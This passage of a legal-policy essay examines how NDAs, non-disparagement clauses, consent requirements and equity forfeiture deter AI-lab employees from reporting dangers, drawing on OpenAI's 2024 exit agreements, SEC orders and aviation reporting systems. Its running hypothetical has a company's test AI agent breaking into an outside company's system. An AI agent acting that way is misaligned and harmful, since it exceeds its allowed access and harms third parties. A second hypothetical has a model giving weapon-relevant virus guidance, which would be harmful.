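An AI developer can sue a former employee for breaching a confidentiality agreement, but to win damages it would have to show how much her disclosure cost. That is hard to calculate when the disclosure was a warning about a dangerous model, and the legal bills may frighten her more than the likely award. The company can also seek an injunction, an order to stop speaking. American judges rarely forbid speech in advance, but many employment contracts require disputes to go to private arbitrators, who may be more willing to do so. In March 2025, after Meta invoked a non-disparagement clause in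 her severance agreement, an emergency arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, to stop promoting her critical memoir. She testified before a Senate subcommittee a month later.

AI start-ups pay much of their staff's compensation in equity (shares or similar interests), which employees earn over several years ("vesting") and often can sell only when the company lets them. If the contract allows the company to cancel a former employee's equity, the company can punish her without going to court, and she has to sue to get it back.

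### What each clause deters

The confidentiality clause is the broadest. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, pointed out in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that confidential information includes trade secrets but also internal discussions, and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. Under a definition like that, the engineer's logs are confidential, and so is the meeting at which somebody decided not to tell the outside company. She probably won't know exactly what the definition covers, so she may keep quiet about things she could lawfully mention.

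A prior-consent clause requires an insider to ask the company before she contacts an authority. To ask, she has to identify herself to people who may be responsible for the incident she wants to report, and probably tell them what she knows. A clause that requires only advance notice leaves her technically free to go ahead but exposes her in much the same way. Both clauses are especially effective at deterring early reports, made when she has a suspicion and some logs but cannot yet prove anything.

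A non-disparagement clause deters an engineer from saying that she thinks an incident was avoidable, and that opinion may be more useful to outsiders than another technical detail. Some agreements also forbid signers to mention that the clause exists, so outsiders cannot tell whether a former employee is silent because she is satisfied or because she signed such an agreement.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. An employee who has waived her right to this award can still report, but she may lose her career with no prospect of compensation, and she will find it harder to hire a lawyer who works for a share of the award.

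Equity forfeiture adds a penalty for breaking the contract's other promises. According to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton said that the company's sign-on agreements had historically threatened employees with the loss of vested equity if it fired them for "cause", which included breach of confidentiality. He added that an employee who realised the company had broken one of its own commitments could turn only to the company.

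### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, put nearly $2 million at risk. That May, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the company's exit agreement in Vox, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his site. The agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that it existed. Those who refused to sign it, or signed and broke it, could lose all their vested equity. The legal scholars Bullock and Arnold (2025) note that the ban would have covered criticism based on publicly known facts.

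Sam Altman replied on X that "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop", Business Insider reported. He apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the threat but should have. Within days Vox published company documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. One, dated April 10, 2023 and signed by Altman, set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave the company very wide powers over that equity. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that he did know. His signature shows that he approved the powers, but executives sign many long documents, and it does not prove he knew that staff were using this one to press departing colleagues.

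OpenAI quickly gave way, telling former employees in May that it was releasing them from their non-disparagement promise. According to a letter to Altman that the U.S. Senate (2024) published on August 8, the company told senators on July 31 that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees and updated its documents. OpenAI thus admitted that the terms existed and had been a mistake, but not that they were illegal. A threat to take someone's equity can keep her quiet even if the company never carries it out.

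### The right to warn

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo, Hilton and Saunders were among the seven who gave their names. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

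The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
- Companies should provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies should let staff raise concerns with those recipients and with the public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
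- Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request goes furthest, because it would sometimes excuse an employee for publishing things she had promised to keep secret. The signatories accepted that she should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but they wanted her to remain free to go public until then. A company could fairly object that the employee would be judging whether its process was adequate and whether it had failed, and that she could not undo the disclosure if she was wrong. The signatories could answer that the existing contracts let the company make all of those judgments about its own conduct.

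An OpenAI spokesperson told InformationWeek that the company agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep talking to governments and other groups. The spokesperson did not commit OpenAI to any of the four requests. Hilton welcomed OpenAI's retreat on equity but noted that employees could still fear being fired or sued for damages.

### The complaint to the SEC

In a July 1, 2024 letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers said the exit papers were only part of the problem. They had already filed a formal complaint and wanted the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage reporting, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

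*OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (Luskin, 2024) describes the four violations in the whistleblowers' complaint. Luskin worked for their law firm, so her article is a good guide to their claims but not independent evidence for them. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, that OpenAI required secrecy about agreements that themselves broke securities law, and that employees had to waive the awards Congress had created for whistleblowers. Their lawyers wanted OpenAI fined even if it had since corrected its contracts, and wanted all current and former staff notified that the improper terms were void.

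Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has campaigned for whistleblowers for decades, had a copy of the letter. On August 1, Grassley (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how many employees had asked in that time for permission to disclose information to federal authorities. For each request, he also asked what the employee had proposed to disclose and whether the company had allowed it.

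If employees had asked for permission, the records would show how OpenAI used its veto. An absence of requests could equally mean that employees had nothing to report or that they were afraid to ask. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer to the question about permission.

In the letter of August 8, members of Congress asked whether OpenAI's employee handbook or its employment agreement would prevail if the two conflicted. OpenAI had said that the handbook now made clear that staff could report to any government agency. In American companies the agreement usually prevails, because handbooks tend to state that they are not contracts. An employee who relied on the handbook's permission when her agreement prohibited reporting would be taking a considerable risk.

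The SEC does not appear to have taken any public action against OpenAI over the agreements, so the allegations about the company's consent requirement remain unproven. The SEC normally keeps investigations confidential, so it may have looked into the complaint and closed it, but an order with a penalty would be public. In September 2024 it announced penalties totalling more than $3 million against seven other companies for agreements that impeded whistleblowers.

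### Rule 21F-17

The whistleblowers relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. There is an exception for some information that lawyers learn while representing a client.

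The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. The SEC treats a clause as a violation in itself, so it does not have to show that the clause kept an employee silent. Three SEC orders show which clauses violate the rule.

KBR, an engineering and construction company, required witnesses in some internal investigations to sign a statement that they could be disciplined, or even dismissed, if they discussed the matter with outsiders without its law department's approval. The SEC's 2015 order against KBR was its first under the rule, and it did not identify anyone whom the statement had stopped from reporting or any attempt to enforce it. KBR paid $130,000, very little for a company of its size. The more valuable result was that KBR changed the statement to say that employees could report possible violations of any federal law to any federal agency without asking the company first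 or telling it afterwards.

In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff waive any right to whistleblower awards. The agreements expressly allowed them to file complaints with the government, but the SEC considered the loss of the money enough to impede reporting.

J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in January 2024 over confidentiality agreements with customers. When it settled a dispute with a retail client for more than $1,000, it often asked the client to keep the settlement and the underlying facts confidential. At least 362 clients signed. The agreements let them respond if the SEC contacted them, but barred them from contacting the SEC themselves. An exception for answering official questions is therefore not enough. It would not help the engineer, because the regulator has not heard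 of the incident.

If OpenAI's agreements said what the whistleblowers alleged, their consent requirement resembled KBR's and their award waiver resembled Monolith's. The closest precedent for the pressure on equity is the SEC's 2023 order against D. E. Shaw, a hedge fund manager. The firm paid a $10 million penalty for requiring departing employees to confirm, as a condition of receiving deferred pay, that they had filed no complaints with any government agency. KBR, Monolith and D. E. Shaw all settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Lawyers treat the orders as reliable guidance, but the orders reflect the SEC's reading of its own rule, and a judge could read it more narrowly.

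### Why a safety warning may fall outside the rule

Rule 21F-17 protects communication about possible violations of securities law. A company violates that law if it misleads people who buy its shares, but not merely because its AI model is dangerous. The rule against fraud applies to private share sales as well as the stock market.

Suppose the engineer's employer is raising money and tells investors that its test agents have never reached an outside system, but she knows from her logs that this is false. If a reasonable investor would consider the break-in important, she has information about a possible securities violation. Someone deciding whether to buy a stake in a company facing lawsuits probably would consider it important. She would be in a similar position if the company had told investors that it followed its published safety procedures and she knew it had skipped them.

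In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main clause of the SEC's anti-fraud rule that private investors sue under, although a half-truth can. If the company has told investors nothing about the subject, the engineer would therefore need to find a statement that the incident made misleading. A colleague who knows only that the next model looks capable of helping to build a weapon may find none, because the company may have told investors candidly how capable the model is.

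Protection against retaliation depends on the same connection, and the Dodd-Frank Act also requires the employee to have reported to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court denied the act's protection to people who report only inside the company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI employees, reminds them of this ruling in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

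The SEC can still indirectly help people whose concerns are purely about safety. A requirement to get permission before contacting "any government agency" impedes reports to the SEC, so the SEC can penalise a company for it even if no one has a securities violation to report. If the company then removes the requirement, as KBR did, it no longer applies to reports to other agencies either. But the SEC cannot protect employees from retaliation for those other reports, a gap that California's SB 53 and the pending federal bill address.

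### Labour law and California's limits

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that a hospital in Michigan broke the law merely by offering laid-off staff severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without endorsing all of the board's reasoning. In February 2025, the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance based on a broad reading of the decision.

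The act would help the engineer if she and her colleagues complained that they were too few to monitor the test agents safely. It does not cover supervisors or managers, which excludes many senior staff, and it gives much weaker protection to complaints about a product. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), television technicians in a pay dispute handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of their station's programmes but did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty. A group of researchers who told the public only that their employer's model was dangerous might also lose the act's protection.

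California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, goes further than federal law. A non-disparagement clause cannot stop an employee there from speaking about discrimination, harassment or retaliation at work (Fortune, 2024). The state's restriction on separation agreements also covers other workplace conduct that the employee reasonably believes is unlawful. It does not limit whom the employee may tell, so it could protect a conversation with a journalist. The engineer could argue that a break-in by a company's test agent is unlawful workplace conduct, and the company would reply that the legislature meant harassment and similar abuses. The same law lets employers protect trade secrets and confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts.

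Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code also bars employers from adopting or enforcing a policy that prevents employees from reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of law to a government agency. Section 1670.11 of the state's Civil Code voids any contract term that waives someone's right to testify in an official proceeding about the other party's alleged criminal conduct when a court order, a subpoena, or a written request from an agency or the legislature calls for the testimony. A state legislative committee could therefore free the engineer to testify about a suspected computer crime by sending her a written request, without a subpoena.

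### Secrecy about wrongdoing

Even where no statute applies, a court can refuse to enforce a promise of silence if enforcement would harm the public more than it would serve the parties' legitimate interests. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Co.* (1972), a surveying company had promised to keep its survey of an oil well confidential. When it discovered that the well slanted under a neighbour's land, it told the neighbour. The well's owners sued for breach of contract, and the Tenth Circuit refused to enforce the promise.

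*Lachman* is closer to the engineer's case than the SEC's orders are, because the surveyors warned the victim rather than a regulator. She could cite *Lachman* if she told the outside company that an agent had entered its system. But it is an old decision under Oklahoma law, and a California judge would not have to follow it.

Courts are more willing to allow disclosures to government officials. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), the First Circuit upheld an order that stopped a drug company from enforcing settlement terms that barred employees from helping the federal agency that investigates workplace discrimination. The judges reasoned that the agency could not do its work if employers could pay witnesses to stay silent.

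The doctrine is a poor basis for planning a disclosure because judges apply it after the fact and case by case. They are likely to be less sympathetic if the employee disclosed more than she needed to or went to the press first. Disclosing a danger that breaks no law is even harder to defend on this ground, because the decisions mostly concern crimes and other legal violations. An engineer who asks a lawyer whether a court would enforce her NDA may be told "probably not", which still leaves her at financial risk.

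### What the companies promise now

A company can promise more than the law requires, and since 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic have published some promises of this kind.

| Developer | Reporting to outsiders | Promise about criticism | What remains unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff may go to government agencies and Congress without telling the company | Told senators in 2024 that it had voided non-disparagement terms for current and former staff | Full employment and exit agreements |
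| Anthropic | The published reporting policy deals with breaches of its own safety policy, reported inside the company | No non-disparagement terms that could discourage public safety concerns | Policies on other misconduct |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | No whistleblowing policy published by January 2026, according to AIWI | No comparable published promise found by AIWI's review | The whistleblowing policies themselves |

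OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, and expanded it from three pages to thirteen in January 2026. The new version tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not notify the company first (OpenAI, 2026). If that assurance overrides the contracts, it removes the requirement for company consent that the whistleblowers alleged. The policy now names Congress, which the 2024 version did not, and directs staff to the California attorney general's hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues.

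The older text was clearer about documents. OpenAI (2024) stated that it did not prohibit staff from providing "documents or other information" to agencies. The 2026 policy's section on external reporting mentions reporting concerns but not documents, and another section lists taking documents out of OpenAI's IT system as theft "unless protected by law". The engineer can read this as permission to describe her logs to a regulator, but she has to work out for herself whether she may hand them over.

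The policy does not count journalists or third-party evaluators as outside authorities, and OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct. The policy's European appendix is more permissive because EU law requires it. There, the law may protect someone who goes public if earlier reports produced no appropriate action, if the danger to the public is imminent, or if she reasonably fears that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The policy gives American employees no such assurance. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements still forbid, subject to the right to make protected disclosures. One of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn said the company had objected to his contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels", the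 Hindustan Times reported.

AIWI judged OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published, and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations. It also warned that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable, particularly when the employment contract lets the company dismiss employees at will. The policy also doesn't offer an appeal to employees who disagree with how the company handled their concerns.

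In the summer of 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its standard severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. It said it was removing them and promised not to enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Some former employees said their agreements had also forbidden them to mention those terms. Anthropic said it had never tied such terms to vested equity, so its employees had much less to lose by refusing to sign than OpenAI's did.

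That history probably explains the wording of Anthropic's current promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, rules out non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from "publicly raising safety concerns about Anthropic". Any non-disparagement clause in an agreement will not cover safety concerns, and the signer may reveal that the clause exists. This meets much of the first request in the 2024 letter. The policy does not release anyone from confidentiality, so a former employee can call a model unsafe but may have to leave out the unpublished test result that convinced her. Anthropic can also change the promise, and it has issued eight versions of the policy since first publishing it (Anthropic, 2023).

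Anthropic offers an anonymous channel for reporting suspected breaches of the policy internally and lets staff choose between at least two recipients. A board member can receive complaints about the executive who runs the policy. AIWI cautioned that the separate document explaining this process is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed Anthropic, and its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that the company's answers included provisions to protect external reporting. The provisions themselves would be more useful than the survey answers to an employee deciding whether to call a regulator.

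Little is public about the other three. As listed companies, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have to publish codes of conduct and provide a channel for complaints about accounting, but a code of conduct doesn't have to explain what happens to someone who reports a dangerous model. AIWI's finding dates from January 2026 and may be out of date. An unpublished policy may also be a good one, but outsiders can't check, including researchers deciding whether to take a job there.

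### Repairing a clause

Suppose the engineer's agreement contains the following sentence. It is invented, but each part of it resembles language that has caused trouble.

> Employee shall not disclose Confidential Information to any third party, including any government agency, without the prior written consent of the Legal Department, except as required by law.

The exception at the end looks reassuring, but it helps her only when somebody compels her to speak. If she picks up the telephone and calls a regulator, no law has required her to, so she needs consent. The sentence combines KBR's fault with J.P. Morgan's. A better version would be longer:

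> Employee shall keep Confidential Information secret. Nothing in this or any other Company agreement or policy prevents Employee from reporting to, answering or assisting any government agency, law enforcement body or legislature about conduct that Employee reasonably believes is unlawful or creates a substantial danger to public health or safety. Employee may do so without being asked, without the Company's permission, and without telling the Company before or afterwards. Employee may keep any whistleblower award. The Company will not dismiss, sue, or withhold pay or equity from Employee for such a report.

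The reference to other agreements and policies addresses a question members of Congress asked OpenAI about its handbook. The phrase "without being asked" covers people who volunteer information. The wording about danger goes further than federal law generally requires of private employers, and it matters most to an employee who has seen an alarming test result but no crime. The last sentence turns a policy against retaliation into a contractual promise, so the employee could sue if the company broke it.

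The redraft still protects the company's secrets from competitors and the press. It gives her no right to disclose privileged conversations with the company's lawyers, and it doesn't specify which files she may copy. A lawyer would also add the notice about trade-secret immunity that federal law encourages employers to include. A developer that accepted all of the 2024 letter's requests would need another sentence allowing disclosure to independent experts and, as a last resort, the public.

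New wording also does not help people who signed the old version, left, and have not heard about the change. The SEC's settlement with KBR addressed this by requiring the company to try to contact employees who had signed the earlier statement and tell them that they did not need its permission.

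## Whether consent requirements protect proceedings or suppress scrutiny

KBR paid a penalty for requiring witnesses to get its lawyers' permission before speaking to outsiders. The Commerce Department also requires its staff to get permission before they testify, but courts have mostly accepted that requirement. Whether this difference in treatment is justified depends on how institutions use their power to refuse. Defenders of consent requirements think institutions use it mainly to keep proceedings orderly, while critics think they use it to hide things.

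### The protective argument

The case for making insiders ask first has three premises:

1. Testimony that nobody has coordinated can expose privileged, personal or dangerous information, and can pass off one employee's opinion as the institution's position.
2. The institution is best placed to judge when that will happen.
3. The institution will release what a proceeding needs.

If all three are true, asking for consent costs a court some time and prevents harm that may be impossible to undo.

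Loss of privilege is the clearest example of the harm that testimony without consent can do. In *Authority of the Office of Government Ethics to Issue Touhy Regulations* (2001), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the U.S. Office of Government Ethics that it could issue its own Touhy regulation. An employee who testifies without telling the agency is more likely to reveal confidential deliberations, and a court could then find that the agency had waived its privilege. A company has the same worry about its lawyers' advice, and an AI developer's logs may also contain customers' private conversations.

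Critics can answer that courts already have narrower protections. A lawyer can object to a single question, a judge can seal a transcript, and a witness can begin by saying that she speaks only for herself. These protections are useless if the institution's lawyers learn of the testimony only afterwards. That is a good reason to require witnesses in lawsuits to give notice, but it doesn't by itself justify letting the institution forbid the testimony once its lawyers are present and able to object.

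The institution usually knows more than anyone else about what a disclosure could damage. A developer's security team can tell which line of a log would let a stranger repeat a break-in, while the engineer who found the log may not notice it. But the institution knows much less about how much the evidence matters to someone else's case. The written demands that Commerce requires help close that gap, and its lawyers may negotiate a narrower request. A judge who knows little about hacking tools or trade secrets can still read disputed papers in private and hear both sides explain them, which is roughly what the government's lawyer in *Touhy* seems to have offered.

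The assumption that institutions will release what a proceeding needs is the hardest to defend, because the rules do not require them to. Counsel at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether an employee's voluntary testimony would "clearly be in the interests of EPA", not whether the court needs it. Under the Department of Commerce's regulation, a refusal is not a claim that the evidence is privileged or irrelevant, so the department can withhold evidence without asserting any ground that a judge would recognise.

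Agency lawyers could fairly reply that reported cases overrepresent refusals. People sue when an agency refuses a request, but when it lets a tester testify, there is usually no dispute for a court to write about. Still, Commerce's regulation doesn't require the department to publish how many requests it grants, so outsiders cannot check whether refusals are rare.

### The suppression argument

Critics of consent requirements start from different premises:

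1. Insiders hold facts that no outsider can get.
2. The institution gains by withholding some of those facts.
3. Insiders treat a duty to ask as a veto.

If these are true, a consent requirement hides the facts that outsiders most need, often without the institution having to refuse anybody.

Outsiders can sometimes get the facts another way. Victims keep logs, bystanders film the police, and litigants can demand documents in discovery. These sources tend to show what happened but not who knew about it beforehand. Hugging Face's log, for example, did not show which model was behind the attack. Discovery also works best for litigants who already know what to ask for.

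When only some police officers may speak, the public can be left with one insider's opinion. *You Have the Duty to Remain Silent* (LoMonte and Terkovich, 2022) describes how the podcast *Serial* covered the Cleveland police officers who shot dead a 12-year-old boy playing with a toy gun. The head of the patrolmen's union was the only representative of the department who would talk. The reporter had to tell listeners that his views might not be typical and that no other officers had permission to speak on the record. Departments often defend such rules as a way to stop one officer's opinion from passing for everyone's, but in Cleveland the rule meant that no colleague could publicly contradict the union head.

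Institutions can gain from disclosure. A company that admits a mistake early may keep its customers' trust and avoid a larger penalty, and the lawyer who decides on a request may have had nothing to do with the mistake. But the harm from disclosure is immediate and falls on particular people and their budgets, whereas the benefit is spread out and may come years later. *ASRS*, NASA's account of the confidential reporting system it runs for American aviation, acknowledges this problem in airlines' internal schemes, where fear of liability can distort an investigation and the company may be tempted to suppress safety information that makes it look bad or helps a competitor. NASA was promoting an alternative to purely internal schemes, so it had a reason to emphasize their faults, but it also praised their ability to collect detail that a national system would miss.

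Insiders may treat a duty to ask as a veto, even though asking can take one email and permission may come the same day. The history of aviation reporting suggests why. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, invited them to report hazards directly to it. After six months it had received no reports, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. Nobody had forbidden pilots to report, but they did not want to tell an organisation that could punish them. A consent requirement makes insiders tell such an organisation first. The comparison is imperfect, since pilots would often have been reporting their own errors and six months is a short trial, but an engineer who shares responsibility for a test may be similarly reluctant.

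### What accident investigators may say

The best case for restricting insiders' testimony comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It does not regulate airlines or manufacturers, and it wants to find causes without its staff becoming witnesses for either side in the lawsuits that follow.

The NTSB's *Testimony of Board Employees* (2011), Part 835 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires investigators to get approval from the board's general counsel before they testify about an accident. They may describe facts they gathered firsthand that are not reasonably available elsewhere, but may not give expert opinions. In damages suits, they answer questions in a deposition or in writing rather than in court, and only once for each investigation, so lawyers in related suits have to share the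 opportunity.

The U.S. Code separately bars anyone from using any part of a board accident report as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from that accident. Otherwise, the board's finding of "probable cause" could settle a lawsuit before the jury had heard the parties' own experts. The board also relies heavily on its investigators' opinions when it deliberates, and does not want litigants to obtain those opinions through testimony.

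Litigants can usually get the investigators' factual findings despite the restriction. In civil cases the general counsel normally waits to allow testimony until the investigators' factual report is in a public file, and litigants may use that report in court. A family suing an airline has the measurements and wreckage findings before it asks to question anyone, and it can hire its own expert to interpret them. Former investigators do not need approval to testify, although the limits on what they may say still apply. But there is no public file for a Commerce tester's unpublished finding, so if her department refused to let her testify, a litigant could have no evidence of it.

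The NTSB also controls other people's disclosures. When its investigators request technical help, it invites manufacturers and operators to join investigations as "parties", which must not publish information from the investigation without its approval. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company had publicly discussed the driver's conduct. Tesla said that it had withdrawn voluntarily. Unlike most corporate consent clauses, which protect the company from inquiries, this requirement protected an inquiry from a company with an interest in its outcome.

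These rules can deprive litigants of evidence. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology Company*, a federal court in Washington state struck out a board report and parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. The party using the report had correctly argued that factual information from an investigation is admissible, but a lawyer has to take it from the investigators' factual report, not the board's final report.

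Cockpit recordings are treated differently because a judge decides who hears them. A litigant can obtain a recording if the judge listens to it privately and concludes that the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial. The judge must then issue a protective order that confines the recording to the case. Congress did not give the institution that holds the recordings the final say, even though they can include dead pilots' last words, which are among the most sensitive kinds of evidence.

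### Limiting how a statement may be used

Forbidding a statement is different from limiting how people may use it afterwards. If the engineer's employer forbids her to report the break-in, nobody outside learns about it. Officials do learn about the danger under a law that lets her report it but bars them from using the report to punish her, though they lose one possible piece of evidence.

American aviation adopted a use limit after an accident that a warning might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and survived. They told their company, which warned its own pilots. According to NASA, there was no way to share the warning with other airlines. Linda Connell,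 who ran NASA's reporting system until 2018, told AOPA that United had also alerted the FAA, which "didn't know what to do with the information". In both accounts, the warning failed to spread even though nobody had forbidden sharing it.

After pilots ignored the FAA's own reporting scheme, their union insisted that somebody else receive the reports. NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, began collecting them in April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the procedure. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, keeps no copy of it, and removes any other identifying details before sharing the report. The FAA may not use the report for enforcement. If it learns about a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten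 days, and the pilot has a clean record for the previous five years.

NASA received 94,302 reports in 2017. About 42 percent of reports do not involve broken rules, so many people who report are not seeking immunity. These numbers do not measure how common each hazard is, because people choose what to report. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that insiders will speak candidly only if their employer controls what information is released.

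AI developers could not copy the system unchanged. NASA passes reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities along with the reporter's identity. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers, that might be a crime, so under the same rules the engineer who reported it would lose her anonymity in the kind of case where she most needed it. Legislators would have to decide in advance how to treat intrusions that nobody intended.

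European aviation law goes further by making some reports compulsory while protecting the people who make them. Regulation 376/2014 requires authorities to remove identifying details and generally forbids punishment for honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, cites the regulation as evidence that a duty to report is compatible with fair treatment of the reporter. It proposes a similar approach for the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents.

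Promises of confidentiality can become a reason to withhold information. In 2007 NASA refused a journalist's request for the results of a large survey of pilots, partly because publication might damage public confidence in airlines. After an outcry, FlightGlobal reported, NASA reviewed what it could legally release under the confidential terms on which pilots had answered. It released a redacted version at the end of that year. Protecting the pilots' names was reasonable, but the pilots had not asked NASA to protect the airlines by withholding the survey's totals.

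### A lawsuit between strangers

The protective argument is strongest when the institution has no stake in the outcome, as in *Boron Oil Company v. Downie* (Fourth Circuit, 1989). People in West Virginia had sued an oil company over an alleged gasoline leak at a service station. Both sides subpoenaed Jack Downie, an EPA official who had investigated it. He was willing to testify if his superiors approved, but they told him not to. The appeals court held that neither the state court nor the federal court that took over the dispute could compel him to testify.

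The EPA had good reasons to be careful. Gasoline leaks are common, and an inspector who testified in every resulting lawsuit would have little time for inspections. The agency also wants to stay impartial among private litigants, though that concern was weaker here because both sides had requested the testimony and it did not obviously favour either. The suppression argument explains little in a case like this, because the two private parties might lose the only neutral witness to the leak even if the EPA had nothing to hide.

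A single deposition, shared between the parties and limited to what Downie saw, would have met most of the EPA's concerns. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1994), the Ninth Circuit likewise accepted in *Exxon Shipping* that private litigants should not commandeer government employees, but it left judges to weigh the burden on the government. In a lawsuit between other parties, then, an institution has a good claim to decide when and how its staff testify, but a much weaker claim to withhold facts that nobody else has.

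### An inquiry into the institution itself

An institution under investigation is unlikely to release what investigators need. Its lawyers may be honest and still give too much weight to sparing their colleagues embarrassment. The argument that consent requirements suppress scrutiny applies fully here, because the institution has the most reason to withhold the facts that would show it was at fault.

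Commerce partly recognises this by exempting its own lawsuits and Congress, but these exemptions depend on the form of the proceeding. They would not cover the hospital's suit against the developer, even though the tester's evidence may show that Commerce knew about a danger and did nothing. Minnesota's prosecutors faced the same problem.

Institutions still have some need for coordination. An investigator might ask about a colleague's medical leave or a lawyer's advice, and the institution should be able to object. Its lawyer can receive notice and raise specific objections before a judge. Notice works for a deposition that everyone knows about, but requiring it before a confidential report would expose the employee making the report.

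### A criminal defendant who needs the evidence

Suppose the police charge a student with breaking into the outside company's system. He had once scanned the same network, and investigators mistook him for the intruder. The engineer's logs show that her employer's test agent broke in.

The company seems to have no interest that could justify keeping her silent. The US Constitution gives a criminal defendant the right to compel witnesses, so the student's lawyer could subpoena her, and her NDA would not excuse her from answering. But the lawyer has no reason to know that she exists. Prosecutors must hand over favourable evidence that they or the police hold, but not evidence held by a private company that has told them nothing. She would have to approach the defence herself, and a clause requiring her employer's permission would apply when she tried to do so.

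Courts worked out the principle for government evidence before *Touhy*. In *United States v. Andolschek* (1944), Judge Learned Hand held that the government had to choose between prosecuting people and using a Treasury regulation to withhold from them official reports that bore on the charges.

The Pittsburgh police imposed a consent requirement on officers testifying for the defence. Under the old rule, these officers had to notify the prosecutor and wear civilian clothes. In March 1999 Officer Robert Swartzwelder, an expert on the use of force, told the police bureau that he had been subpoenaed to testify for a former colleague charged with murder after shooting a motorist. That July, while the case was pending, the police chief replaced the notice rule with an order requiring officers to obtain clearance before testifying. In *Swartzwelder v. McNeilly* (2002), the Third Circuit upheld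 a preliminary injunction against the order on First Amendment grounds. The bureau had a legitimate interest in stopping jurors from mistaking an officer's opinion for its own position, but an officer in civilian clothes could have told jurors that he was not speaking for the bureau.

Even in national security cases, where the argument for secrecy is strongest, the government does not have an unconditional veto over disclosing evidence. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, it can ask a judge to let it replace a secret with a summary or an admission. If the judge finds the substitute inadequate and the attorney general still refuses to disclose the secret, the judge can dismiss the charges rather than let the defendant be convicted without that evidence.

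### A disclosure that would teach mass harm

Suppose one of the engineer's colleagues finds a way to make an unreleased model explain, correctly and in detail, how to make a dangerous virus more contagious. She wants to warn somebody, but if she publishes the exchange to prove her point, she may teach the method to people who could use it.

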